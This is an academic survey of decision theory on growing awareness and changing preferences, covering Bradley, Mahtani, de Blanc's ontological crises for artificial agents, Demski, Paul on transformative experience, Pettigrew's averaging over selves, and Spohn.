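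They apply the same rule when an agent comes to believe in a connection she had thought impossible. During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about the bowls and about the fever, but had never supposed that the bowls could contribute to the fever. A discovery like this can also rule out something the agent used to believe, and Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later developed a version of the theory that allows for this.

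The rule doesn't determine how much credence a new possibility should get. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine which credences to start with either. That is fair, but it leaves many preferences undetermined. For example, Ines will still prefer the Speedy ticket to the £50 if she gives the third horse a credence of 0.1, but not if she gives it 0.2.

### The same rule for desires

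In a 2017 book, Bradley proposed a parallel rule for desirabilities. As Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, quotes it, an agent who becomes aware of possibilities incompatible with her old ones should "conserve all prior relational beliefs and preferences". Let D be the proposition that one of the old possibilities is true. With p and v for her old credences and desirabilities, and q and w for her new ones, we can write the two halves of this rule as:

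q(X | D) = p(X)

w(X | D) = v(X)

The first line keeps the ratios between Ines's credences in the old possibilities, and the second keeps the differences between their desirabilities. Suppose she values the walk at 7 and the museum at 6, and decides that orienteering would be worth 9. She now likes orienteering best, but still prefers the walk to the museum by 1. This seems right, since hearing about a new sport gives her no reason to think better of the museum.

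### Which ratios to keep

Mahtani showed that an agent can't always keep every ratio between its credences. Suppose you are staying with Bob, who rents a room from a landlord living in the same flat. You hear singing in the shower, and your credence is 0.5 that it's the landlord and 0.5 that it's Bob. As far as you know, Bob is the only tenant, so your credence that a tenant is singing is also 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. If you keep the ratio of "landlord" to "Bob" and also the ratio of "landlord" to "a tenant", then "Bob" and "a tenant" must stay equally probable, which leaves no credence for the other tenant being the singer.

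In this case it seems sensible to keep your credences in the landlord and Bob in the same ratio. If the other tenant gets 0.2, the landlord and Bob get 0.4 each. Now suppose someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you think the tails side always shows a lion. You discover that some coins show Stonehenge instead. If Stonehenge gets 0.2, heads should stay at 0.5 and the lion should fall to 0.3. The two cases have the same formal structure, so no rule based only on your earlier credences can give the right answer in both.

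Steele and Stefánsson suggested in a draft that the ratio rule should apply only to pairs of propositions for which the new possibility is irrelevant as evidence. Mahtani points out that this version would keep the ratio between the probabilities of heads and lion the same, so learning about Stonehenge would make tails more probable than heads.

The rule for desirabilities has the same problem. Before Ines heard of orienteering, the only way she could imagine spending Saturday in the hills was on a walk, so "a day in the hills" and "a walk" were both worth 7, 1 more than the museum. If both must keep that lead, they must remain equal. But a day in the hills could now be either a walk or orienteering, and its desirability is a weighted average of theirs. Unless she is certain that she won't go orienteering, this average can equal the desirability of the walk only if she likes the two activities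 equally. Keeping the lead would therefore require her to like orienteering exactly as much as walking, even though she has only just heard of it.

Bradley accepts Mahtani's objection. He favours a solution from Joe Roussos, which *Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos 2024) develops into a formal model. The agent first decides which new propositions correspond to which old ones, then applies the ratio rule. In the flat example, your old proposition "a tenant is singing" corresponds to the new proposition "Bob is singing". In the coin example, your old proposition "it lands lion side up" corresponds to "it lands tails". Roussos suggests that the agent should choose the correspondences that disturb her earlier reasoning as little as possible, but works this out only for a special case.

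This makes the rule consistent, but most of the difficulty is now in choosing the correspondences. We can choose them for the coin because your reason for a credence of 0.5 had nothing to do with the engraving. An agent who remembered the credence but not the reason for it couldn't tell which ratio to keep.

Mahtani's own explanation is that you had some attitude to the new possibility all along. If you had often stayed in a small, cosy flat with Bob and his landlord, you would be astonished to find another tenant in the shower. You would hardly be surprised if it were your first visit and the flat looked like shared accommodation. You hadn't thought of another tenant in either case, so something other than your conscious credences must explain the difference. Whatever explains it could also guide how you revise those credences.

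Bradley replies that a disposition needn't justify a credence. Suppose he has never heard of a quetzal, but would accept even odds on any claim about an unfamiliar thing whose name begins with "q". That disposition doesn't give him a reason to be 50% confident that quetzals can fly. Mahtani's account seems right about possibilities that people have merely overlooked, but she doesn't try to extend it to radically new concepts. It is hard to see, for example, what attitude an ancient Egyptian could have had to a smartphone's battery life.

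### When a new idea changes the old odds

Steele and Stefánsson object that even the right ratios can reasonably change. Suppose your partner is meant to be working late, but you see them going into your best friend's house. You are 90% confident that the two are having an affair and 10% confident that they are just friends. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you, which hadn't crossed your mind. You now have much less reason to suspect an affair, so the odds between your two old explanations change.

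We could handle this case with a weaker rule, Steele and Stefánsson's Awareness Rigidity. It requires only that your credences stay the same supposing that one of the possibilities you originally considered is true. If you give the party a credence of 0.5, the old explanations still split the other 0.5 in the ratio 9 to 1. Your credence in an affair becomes 0.45, and your credence that they are just friends becomes 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55, since people planning a party for you are presumably friends.

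But this doesn't help with refinement. Suppose you think tonight's film is equally likely to be a thriller or a comedy. You then realise its dialogue could be easy or hard to follow. You know the cinema's owner has simple tastes, so you are 80% confident it will be easy, and you think 70% of easy films and 30% of hard ones are thrillers. Your credence in a thriller should then rise from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. Awareness Rigidity rules out this change, because the film was always going to be a thriller or a comedy, so supposing that one of your old possibilities is true doesn't exclude anything.

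One could reply that you should have been more confident of a thriller from the start, since you already knew about the owner's tastes. Steele and Stefánsson answer that you couldn't have made the inference without the idea of difficult dialogue. Bradley prefers to divide the change into two steps. Becoming aware of the new possibility doesn't change the ratios, but any inference you then draw from it may. Steele and Stefánsson see no reason for the second step, because you seem to learn nothing between the two.

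Both sides can accept the final figure of 0.62, so they disagree mainly about how to describe the change. Bradley's description has some value because it makes the old ratios the default and requires a reason for departing from them. If Ines reversed her view of Speedy and Steady just because another horse was running, we could fairly ask her why. But if she has an answer, such as that Steady runs better in a large field, the rule can't show that she is wrong. *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* similarly argues that rationality constrains responses to new possibilities much less than responses to new evidence.

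Another approach is to keep conditioning. De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that all awareness growth is refinement, because an agent can have a credence in a catch-all proposition such as "some other horse will win". If Ines had given that proposition a credence of 0.2 from the start, her credences in Speedy and Steady would already have been 0.48 and 0.32, and hearing about the third horse wouldn't have changed them. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a person can always make sense of "everything I haven't thought of", and don't think rationality requires her to try.

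Catch-alls are harder to use for preferences, because the agent also has to decide how good the unknown possibilities would be. Karni and Vierø (2016) model people who expect to discover consequences they can't imagine, and who assign a utility to them in advance. Stefánsson argues that these expectations must meet surprisingly strict requirements, though there are hardly any requirements on how a person responds when her awareness actually grows. Ines may change her mind about the museum when she hears of a new sport, but it would be odd for her to expect that change and not change her mind now.

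### Replacing the old categories

So far, each agent could still use her old categories after learning new ones, but sometimes a new theory replaces the old categories. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2018) imagines a program whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, where its designers have defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the program adopts a quantum model in which atoms aren't basic objects, its goal may no longer have a clear meaning. The designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the program's sensor readings, but de Blanc objects that they care about the region itself and the readings are only a proxy for it.

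De Blanc offers a procedure for simple models with a finite number of states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent makes an observation. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another matrix, A, gives the probability of each observation in each state. The agent has a utility function U for the states of its old model and needs one for the states of its new model.

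To construct it, de Blanc uses a map φ that gives, for each new state, a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state j is then the average utility of the old states i that it corresponds to:

U′(j) = Σ φ(i | j) × U(i)

A second map, ψ, goes from old states to new ones. (De Blanc writes it as φ⁻¹, although it needn't be an exact inverse.) The maps should let each model simulate the other. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there and translate the result back, we should get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and corresponding states should lead to similar observations.

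De Blanc measures any mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution P and an approximation Q, this is Σ P × log(P/Q), which is zero if they agree and large if Q gives little probability to something that P makes likely. Writing D for the sum of these divergences over the columns of two matrices, and using 0 and 1 for the old and new models, the procedure chooses φ and ψ to minimise:

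Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

(De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each of the two observation terms, which fits neither the accompanying description nor the sizes of the matrices.)

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran a search from ten random starting points, and the table below shows the results for the best maps found. The last column applies the same map to a different goal.

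| New square | Corresponding old square | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With de Blanc's goal, the agent still wants to stand at the right end. Most people would give the same answer, although de Blanc allows that someone might conceivably prefer the fourth square, because the corridor is longer than the agent thought.

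### Where the procedure gives arbitrary answers

The other goal causes more trouble because the agent's old target was both the third square from the left and the second from the right, which are different squares in the longer corridor. The procedure gives full utility to the second from the right. This is wrong if the designers chose the target because a lamp hangs three squares from the left-hand door, but the old model doesn't include their reason.

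The middle square's utility of 0.496 is also odd. Even if the agent knows exactly where it is, it values being there as much as an almost even chance of having reached its target. The figure measures how well two models match, and nothing in the original goal implies that the middle square is half as good as the target.

In other cases the procedure doesn't determine a single answer. Suppose the corridor is a ring of squares that all look the same, and the agent wants to be on a particular one. Rotating the old model leaves all its predictions unchanged, so any map that minimises the mismatch has rotated versions that do just as well. The agent's new goal would then depend on where the search started. Even in the straight corridor, the search found several maps that no small adjustment could improve.

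The procedure also gives an answer when there may be no right one. Suppose a woman's greatest wish is to please a river god, whose moods she thinks cause the floods. She then learns that the floods depend on rainfall upstream. Since dry weather in the new model predicts what the god's good moods predicted in the old one, the best map would probably match them, and she would want dry weather for its own sake. Because every new utility is an average of old ones, she could never value anything in the new model more than she had valued pleasing the god.

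De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, notes that it would take too much computation for large models, and presents it as a starting point. More fundamentally, the method compares the models only by what they predict, so it can identify which states behave alike, but not which similarities mattered to the agent.

### Valuing events without complete worlds

The problem arises because the agent assigns utilities to complete states of a particular model. Abram Demski argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* that this is unnecessary. In Jeffrey's theory, an agent can assign desirabilities directly to events such as "the room is warm", without calculating them from a list of complete worlds. It can therefore care about tables and chairs as directly as it cares about quarks.

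Demski also wants to allow for preferences that no computer could work out from a complete description of a world. Suppose pressing a button is worth 10, whenever the agent does it, and never pressing it is worth −10. A computer reading an endless record of the agent's days can't confirm from any finite part that the agent never presses the button. But the agent can still value its prospects. If its credence that it will ever press the button is 0.5, its prospects are worth 0. If it lets some days pass and this credence falls to 1/3, they are worth about −3.3. Pressing the button now is worth 10, so the agent should press it.

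This approach makes some changes of theory less disruptive. Suppose an agent values a warm room at 10 and a cold one at 0, and then learns to describe rooms in quantum terms. If a room that fits some quantum description has a 70% chance of being warm, and nothing else about the description matters to the agent, the description is worth 7. The arithmetic is the same as de Blanc's, but the weights are now the agent's credences about how its old and new categories relate. The agent can correct these credences by measuring rooms with a thermometer, but it couldn't correct a map chosen for its fit between two models that way.

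However, the agent needs both sets of categories and some credences that connect them. The standard axioms for Jeffrey's theory let any event be split further, so an agent that satisfied them would already have attitudes to an unlimited number of finer descriptions. Awareness grows only in agents that lack some of these descriptions. Bradley accepts that such endless splitting seems to be in tension with a theory for agents of limited abilities. A real agent has to add the new descriptions to its list and then decide which of its old attitudes should carry over to them, as Mahtani's examples require.

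A related criticism, from a review published with Demski's post, is that Demski doesn't explain what language the events come from or how observations should change their desirabilities. The reviewer agrees that changing categories are a real problem, but thinks these gaps mean Jeffrey's theory offers at most a hint of a solution. The reviewer adds that another theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, can handle new categories and keep a utility function, though it has its own restrictions.

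Demski hopes to fill the gap with logical induction, a method for assigning credences to statements that an agent hasn't yet proved or disproved. The agent could revise its valuations in any way that didn't make it too easy to exploit. But Demski accepts that if delay has some benefit, such an agent might put off pressing the button forever while always expecting to press it eventually.

Valuing events directly doesn't help the woman who stops believing in the river god, either. She now assigns zero credence to every way of pleasing him, so these no longer affect the value of anything she could do. If she also cared about the river or the people living beside it, those desires remain and can guide her. If she cared only about the god, Jeffrey's theory doesn't determine what she should want instead.

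## Choosing when one's fundamental preferences will change

The woman who stopped believing in the river god didn't choose to lose her greatest wish, but people also make choices that they expect will change what they fundamentally want. Suppose Ines is deciding whether to have a child. She would now rather keep her weekends free for trips to the hills, but she has watched friends become parents and come to prefer an evening with the baby to anything they used to do with her. If the same would happen to her, it isn't obvious whether she should choose by the preferences she has now or by the ones she would have later. She may not know what those later preferences would be.

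### Valuing a life one can't imagine

People usually approach this decision by imagining life with a child and life without one, and choosing the life they think would be better to live. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that a choice made this way can't be rational. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, set out the argument in steps, roughly as follows:

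1. Having a child would give Ines a new kind of experience.
2. She can't know what such an experience is like until she has had it.
3. If she doesn't know what it is like, she can't judge how good it would be for her.
4. If she can't judge how good one outcome would be, she can't rationally choose between it and another.

So Ines can't rationally choose to have a child or to remain childless. To support the second and third steps, Paul uses Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows all the facts about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Mary doesn't know what it is like to see red, so she can't tell whether seeing it will delight or frighten her, or how strongly. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something they couldn't have learned without it, and thinks having a first child is such an experience.

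Having a child is usually also personally transformative, meaning that it changes a person's core preferences, and this makes the decision harder still. Even if Ines could accurately imagine looking after a baby at three in the morning, she would be judging it by her present preferences rather than those she would have as a parent.

She might try to decide on grounds she does understand, such as a wish to pass on her genes. Paul replies that the experience of having the child could be good or bad enough to outweigh any such reason.

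Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, identifies three assumptions behind the argument. Decision theory has to guide a person's deliberation, not just assess her final choice. The felt quality of a life has to matter to the choice. And she has to estimate that quality by imagining the life, because otherwise her choice won't be authentic. Without the first assumption, someone who decided to have a child because it rained on her birthday could count as rational if having a child happened to maximise her expected utility.

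### Choosing in order to find out

Paul's own answer, as Villiger explains it, is to choose based on "revelatory value", the value of discovering what a life is like, whether it turns out good or bad. Someone who has never tasted durian fruit can't compare its taste with an apple's, but she can ask whether she wants to find out what it tastes like. Ines can likewise ask whether she wants to discover what being a parent is like and how it would change her preferences.

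*Preference Change* objects that this answer conflicts with Paul's own standard, which requires an authentic choice to rest on acquaintance with the outcomes, through experience or imagination. Ines doesn't imagine parenthood to decide whether she wants to discover it, so a choice based on discovery isn't authentic by that standard. Paul could relax the standard and require only that Ines be acquainted with her own curiosity. But Ines is just as well acquainted with her trust in her friends' advice, so following it would then seem authentic too.

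Villiger reports two further objections. If the value of the unknown experience can outweigh every other value, it can presumably outweigh the value of discovery. Curiosity also gives little guidance when both options are transformative, as in a choice between having a child and emigrating alone.

### What other people can tell her

Dougherty and colleagues reject the third step, because a person can know how good an experience is without knowing what it is like. Someone who has never spent a year in solitary confinement can tell that it would be bad. Dougherty and colleagues also imagine a fairground "Mystery Closet" that offers a very rare experience for free. Thousands have tried it, and all of them greatly valued it. Mary doesn't know what happens inside, but she has excellent evidence that she would value it too. If half of those who try durian like it and half find it slightly nauseating,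 she can give each possibility a credence of 0.5. She can also watch what people do and draw on her own partly similar experiences.

They add that if Paul's argument worked, it would apply to almost every decision. If someone asks Mary on a first date, she should have a small credence that accepting will eventually lead to parenthood. If she can't put a value on parenthood, she can't work out the expected utility of accepting. Sharadin (2015) similarly argues that reasonable expectations about an experience are enough for a rational choice.

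The philosopher Richard Pettigrew builds this reply into expected utility theory by treating a person's future utility as one more thing she is uncertain about. In an example from *Preference Change*, 40% of parents give having children a utility of 2 and 60% give it 4. If Ines resembles these parents as they were before they had children, her expected utility for having a child is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2. Paul answers that such statistics are too coarse to show how a particular person will find parenthood, and that relying on them isn't authentic. But expected utility is meant for handling coarse evidence, and the demand for authenticity has the problems we have just seen.

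Testimony helps less with the change in core preferences. Parents who say they are glad they had children are judging by the preferences that parenthood gave them. Ines can learn from them how she would probably feel, but not whether she should choose by the preferences she would have then.

### Reasons besides the experience

Kevin Reuter and Michael Messerli accept that a person can't know what the experience will be like, but deny that it has to decide the matter. In their model, which *Preference Change* describes, a person gives each consideration a weight and then scores how far it favours each option. Suppose a partner's wishes have a weight of 0.4 and entirely favour having a child, while finances have a weight of 0.35 and favour neither option. The experience has a weight of 0.25 and an unknown score. Without it, having a child scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.575 and not having one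 scores 0.175. Even if the experience counted entirely against having a child, not having one would score only 0.425.

When Reuter and Messerli surveyed people about such choices, the experience usually had too little weight to prevent a decision, and parents and non-parents gave it similar weight. But a later study found evidence that people give it less weight because they find it hard to evaluate, not because they think it unimportant. The model also caps every score at 1, so a terrible experience can't outweigh everything else, which is the possibility that worries Paul. The reply works for someone who cares more about her partner's wishes than about how parenthood will feel, but it doesn't help someone who mainly wants to know how it will feel.

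### Predicting one's own happiness

If Paul is right, people should be worse at predicting how they will feel after a transformative experience than after an ordinary one. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* (Mathony and Messerli, 2022) tests this using existing studies. In a typical study, some people predict how happy they will be after an event, such as a football match or a serious diagnosis, and researchers compare these predictions with the happiness people report afterwards.

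Mathony and Messerli started with 84 studies from an earlier meta-analysis and excluded those that didn't fit their criteria, including many that asked about particular emotions instead of general happiness. They kept four studies of transformative experiences, with 926 participants, and 44 of other experiences, with 4,104. The average absolute gap between prediction and experience was 0.706 standard deviations for transformative experiences and 0.697 for the others. The difference between these averages was not statistically significant (p = 0.49), and a further test indicated that it was smaller than 0.24, the smallest difference they thought would matter. They conclude that if happiness is a fair measure of what Paul has in mind, her main argument is mistaken.

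Four studies are not many, however, and the test counted participants instead of studies, which probably makes the comparison look more precise than it is. The result also doesn't show that people predict well, since a gap of 0.7 standard deviations is fairly large, though some psychologists attribute much of it to how the questionnaires are worded. And Ines needs to know which of two lives would be better, which she can't learn from the average size of people's errors. She will still choose the happier life if she overestimates her happiness equally in both, but she may not if she overestimates it in one and underestimates it in the other. So the study gives reason to doubt that transformative experiences are especially hard to predict, but not that big decisions are hard.

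### Present preferences or future ones

Now suppose Ines knows what her preferences would become. At present she rates having a child at 4 and not having one at 8. If she has a child, she will rate having one at 9. If she doesn't, she will still rate not having one at 8.

Ines shouldn't have a child if only her present preferences count. Yoaav Isaacs defends the rule that only present preferences count, even when following it means preventing one's later self from getting what she wants. One argument for the rule is that rationality concerns how to achieve the aims a person has now, not those she has given up or hasn't yet adopted. Another is that if Ines cares about her later self, her present utilities already reflect this, so adding her later utilities would count them twice.

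But people don't always care about their later selves in this way. *Preference Change* describes a hypothetical man, Luke, who resents the fact that he will one day prefer fishing to work, and saves less money so that he won't be able to retire. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) imagines Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a white-knuckle theme park at the age of ninety for an extra £50 now. Erik would love the trip today but probably won't at ninety. It would be odd for him to buy it on the basis of what he enjoys now.

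Choosing by future preferences avoids this mistake. But in Ines's case, each later self would prefer the life she has, so their preferences don't settle the choice. We have to compare how highly each would rate her own life. The rating is 9 if she has the child and 8 if she doesn't, so she should have the child. In other cases, neither later self would be content. Pettigrew describes Cheragh, who could write a novel that meets her present literary standards, but whose standards would rise in the process. If she writes it, she will wish she hadn't, and if she doesn't, she will wish she had. Relying on future ratings also makes it too easy to justify a change by its results. A later self may be satisfied because of an attachment that the choice created, as with Harman's young mother, or because a desire machine has altered her brain.

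Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested that a person should ask which preferences she would prefer to have. This question seems to work for Pettigrew's Giang, who values seriousness but would like to value frivolity a little more, and expects that he will if he spends time with a certain friend. But parenthood might also change which preferences Ines would like to have, and then she would have to decide whether her present or her later wish counts.

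### Averaging over selves

Pettigrew proposes that a person's past, present and future selves should all count, as though they were members of a group making a joint decision. The value of an outcome o is then a weighted average:

U(o) = Σ αᵢ × uᵢ(o)

Here uᵢ(o) is the utility that self i assigns to outcome o, and αᵢ is that self's weight. The weights add up to 1, and the only future selves who count are those who would exist if the outcome came about. If the outcomes are uncertain, the person maximises the expected value of U.

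Let w be the weight of Ines's present self and 1 − w the weight of her later self. Having a child is worth 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w, and not having one is worth 8 whatever w is. So she should have a child only if w is below 0.2.

| Weight of present self | Having a child | Not having a child |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 8 |
| 0 | 9 | 8 |

Giving weight to past selves can change which option scores higher. Suppose Ines gives her later self three times the weight of her present self. If only these two selves count, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and not having a child scores 8, while having one scores 7.75. But suppose that at twenty she rated having a child at 7 and not having one at 5. If that earlier self gets a weight of 0.2, leaving 0.2 for her present self and 0.6 for her later self, having a child scores 7.6 and not having one scores 7.4.

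Pettigrew justifies averaging by a principle of minimal mutilation, on which the combined ratings should stay as close as possible to the individual ones. Suppose we combine Ines's ratings at twenty (7 and 5) with her present ones (4 and 8) by taking the higher figure for each outcome, which gives 7 and 8. If we plot each pair of ratings as a point, the new pair is 3 units from each self's. A simple average gives 5.5 and 6.5, which is only about 2.1 units from each. In general, if a combination isn't a weighted average, some weighted average is closer to every self's ratings.

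This is a good argument for averaging if all the selves should have a say, but it doesn't show that they should. Giving the present self all the weight also produces a weighted average, so someone who thinks that only present preferences count can accept the whole argument.

### What could fix the weights

Pettigrew thinks there are few strict requirements on the weights, but that some weights are more reasonable than others. *Preference Change* explains that he gives past selves some weight because we benefit from their sacrifices. If Ines spent her twenties saving for a family, she may owe something to her past self. He follows Parfit in giving more weight to future selves who have more in common with us. For example, a student who despises people who care about money would feel alienated if she studied business only because she expects to become one of them.

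This approach makes it hard to justify having a child when parenthood would change Ines most. It favors having the child only if her later self gets more than 0.8 of the weight, but the more parenthood changes her values, the less weight her later self should get. Podgorski's example of Jekyll and the pill also counts against weighting selves this way.

Pettigrew's standards of reasonableness include some broadly moral ones, such as not selling out one's values. *Preference Change* raises the worry that people would then have to settle ethical questions about their obligations to other selves before they could choose rationally. This isn't obviously a fault, since deciding whether to have a child does raise ethical questions. A bigger problem is that if weights of 0.1 and 0.3 for the present self are both reasonable, the formula allows Ines to choose either way.

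### Whether one scale fits every self

The calculations also assume that a 9 from the later parent is higher than an 8 from the later non-parent. But comparing ratings between selves raises the same difficulty as comparing Ana's with Ben's. Multiplying all the parent's figures by 0.8 would represent her preferences equally well, but her rating of having a child would fall to 7.2, and no weights could then make having a child the better choice. Isaacs raises this difficulty against averaging the ratings of different parents.

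We could use the zero-one rule, which gives each self's best outcome 1 and worst outcome 0, but this removes the difference in strength that we wanted to measure. If having a child and not having one are the only outcomes, each later self will give 1 to the life she has. Having a child can therefore at best tie with not having one, and only if the present self has no weight. We could instead use a common unit that matters equally to every self, such as avoiding an hour of toothache. This may work for small changes, but parenthood could also change how much Ines minds a toothache.

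Pettigrew thinks comparing selves is easier than comparing people, because a later self knows her earlier selves' minds better than even her close friends' minds. But memory is unreliable. As *Preference Change* points out, mothers remember that giving birth hurt, but often can't remember how the pain felt. And Ines will live only one of the two lives, so she will never compare them from memory. OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, likens choosing for future selves to dividing resources between people who can't access one another's minds, and suggests that the two problems might have a common solution.

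### Changes for better and for worse

Even with agreed weights and a common scale, the formula may leave out something important. Economists usually represent expected changes of preference with a decision tree that lists the options, credences and utilities the person would have at each point. Sophisticated choice, for example, needs only this information. Spohn, in *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, argues that this information isn't enough to determine what to do, because two situations can have the same tree but require different decisions.

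Spohn's first pair of cases concerns beliefs. In the first, a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease. Treatment is worth 2 if he has it and −2 if he doesn't, and no treatment is worth −10 if he has it and 2 if he doesn't. He should obviously take a free test that has a 50% chance of showing for certain whether he has the disease and otherwise shows nothing. In the second, a traveller's train will leave at either 8 or 11, with equal probability. The utilities are the same, with going to the station early in place of treatment. If he doesn't write down both times, there is a 50% chance that he will forget one and become certain of the other, so he should obviously write them down. Spohn represents both cases with the same tree, even though the patient should take a 50% chance of becoming certain and the traveller should avoid one.

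A tree can distinguish these cases, however, if it includes the person's present credences about whether his later beliefs will be true. The test makes the patient certain of the truth, while forgetting makes the traveller certain of whichever time he happens to remember. The test therefore raises the patient's expected utility from 0 to 1, and failing to write the times down lowers the traveller's from 0 to −1. In his figures, Spohn assumes that anyone who becomes certain is right, which is true of the patient but not of the traveller.

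This reply doesn't apply to Spohn's second pair of cases, in which a person's tastes may change. In the first, a brochure makes someone want a €3,000 holiday late one evening. She can resolve to book it in the morning, or sleep on it, with a 50% chance that she will no longer want it. In the second, she is about to walk down a street of hawkers whose goods she doesn't think are worth even €5. She can ignore the hawkers, or listen to them and run a 50% risk of coming to want something. Spohn finds it reasonable to sleep on the holiday but ignore the hawkers, though he doesn't think either answer is objectively required.

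In both cases, the option she now prefers has a utility of 1 and the other has 0, and these figures swap if her preference reverses. We can apply each of the earlier rules to this tree:

| Whose utilities count | Acting on the present preference | Leaving it open |
|---|---|---|
| Present self only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Later self only | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted average, with w for the present self | 1 | 1 − w/2 |

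None of the rules favours sleeping on the holiday. Changing the weights doesn't help, because if she commits herself to the holiday, her present and later selves both give it 1. Spohn suggests that the rules leave out whether the person would be in a better or worse position to decide after the change. She thinks she will be a better judge of the holiday once the excitement has worn off, and a worse judge of the trinkets once someone has persuaded her. He doesn't say how to build this into a decision rule.

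### Adding the missing judgement

One repair is to describe the outcomes in more detail, so that a holiday bought on impulse, for instance, can be given a lower value. Spohn accepts that this might work for his examples but expects that someone could construct more complicated pairs with the same problem.

Anaïs Cadilhac and her co-workers, in a paper also called *Preference Change*, object that these trees assign values only to final outcomes and not to the kind of person one becomes on the way. They add a preference for being reasonable rather than impulsive, and let other preferences depend on it. Someone who wants to be reasonable prefers to wait if they want the holiday, and prefers not to listen if they don't want the trinkets.

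This gives the right answers, but only because the model includes a separate preference for each case. Suppose a friend who loves opera offers to take Ines, who expects to dislike it. Like the shopper, she doesn't want something but might come to want it if she gives it a chance. Yet many people would think she should go. A wish not to be impulsive doesn't explain why she should listen to her friend but not to a hawker. The difference seems to be that coming to love opera would be an improvement, while coming to want trinkets would not.

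We could include this judgement by using the proposal in *The Desire Machine* that satisfying a desire is worth more if its object is worth wanting. Suppose we multiply the later self's utility by 0.4 if she gets the holiday or the trinkets, and by 1 if she contentedly goes without. Committing to the holiday is then worth 0.4, and sleeping on it is worth 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7. Ignoring the hawkers is worth 1, and listening to them is worth 0.7. These are the answers we wanted, but they depend on the figure of 0.4, which we chose because we already thought the holiday and the trinkets weren't worth much.

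Spohn leaves such judgements to the person making the decision. She might trust her sober moods, or she might have learned to value her rare excitements. This is sensible for a holiday, since she has been excited before and knows how it usually turns out. But Ines has never been a parent. She may now see a parent's lack of interest in the hills as a loss, and later see her old devotion to them as a little childish. If she uses her present standards to decide which change would be an improvement, she gives her present self a special authority that still needs defending. If she uses her later standards, the parent and the non-parent may each approve of how she turned out. To avoid both problems, she would need a standpoint that doesn't belong to any of these selves, such as that of an ideal adviser who knew what both lives were like.

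## Whether a fully informed standpoint can settle the matter

Many philosophers have held that when a person's viewpoints disagree, the preferences with authority are those she would have if fully informed. In the nineteenth century, Henry Sidgwick discussed a version in which a person's good is what she would desire if she could perfectly forecast what getting it would be like. John Rawls and John Harsanyi later gave their own versions.

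The idea works well for simple mistakes. Someone who reaches for a glass of bleach thinking it is water would stop wanting to drink it once she knew what it was. Similarly, a fully informed Ines would know how her life would go with or without a child. If she preferred one of those lives, it would hardly matter that the present Ines, Ines as a parent and Ines as a non-parent disagree, because each of them knows less than she does.

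### Brandt's test

In 1979 Richard Brandt proposed testing desires by what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at moments when they matter. He considered a desire irrational if it would fade under this treatment, and otherwise rational.

Ines has disliked every hill since she read about a fatal fall, and this dislike may well be irrational by Brandt's test. To apply the test, each time she felt the dislike she would picture the gentle slope in front of her and the many people who have walked up it safely. If the dislike would fade, the test counts it as irrational, though a Humean would have no grounds to criticise it.

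However, the result depends on how a person's mind happens to react. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, by Piper, quotes Brandt as saying that a desire is irrational "only to the extent that repeated self-stimulations would actually diminish it". If Pavel read the same story as Ines but picturing safe slopes would never calm him, his dislike of gentle hills would be rational and hers would not, though both know the same facts. In the chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Piper objects that the test is a kind of conditioning, which separates healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational from irrational ones. Piper adds that the test starts from desires the agent already has, so Ines could use it to examine her love of hills but not to decide whether to acquire a parent's desires.

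### Railton's adviser

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines a person, A, and a second version of that person, A+, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances. On this account, something is good for A if it would satisfy the desires A+ would want A to have, supposing A+ were about to be in A's position.

In Railton's example, a traveller, Lonnie, feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton thinks the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and situation, not because Lonnie-Plus has this wish. The same facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would have it. Tad, another traveller in the same state, drinks clear fluids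 and recovers, and he would recover even if he chose them by luck.

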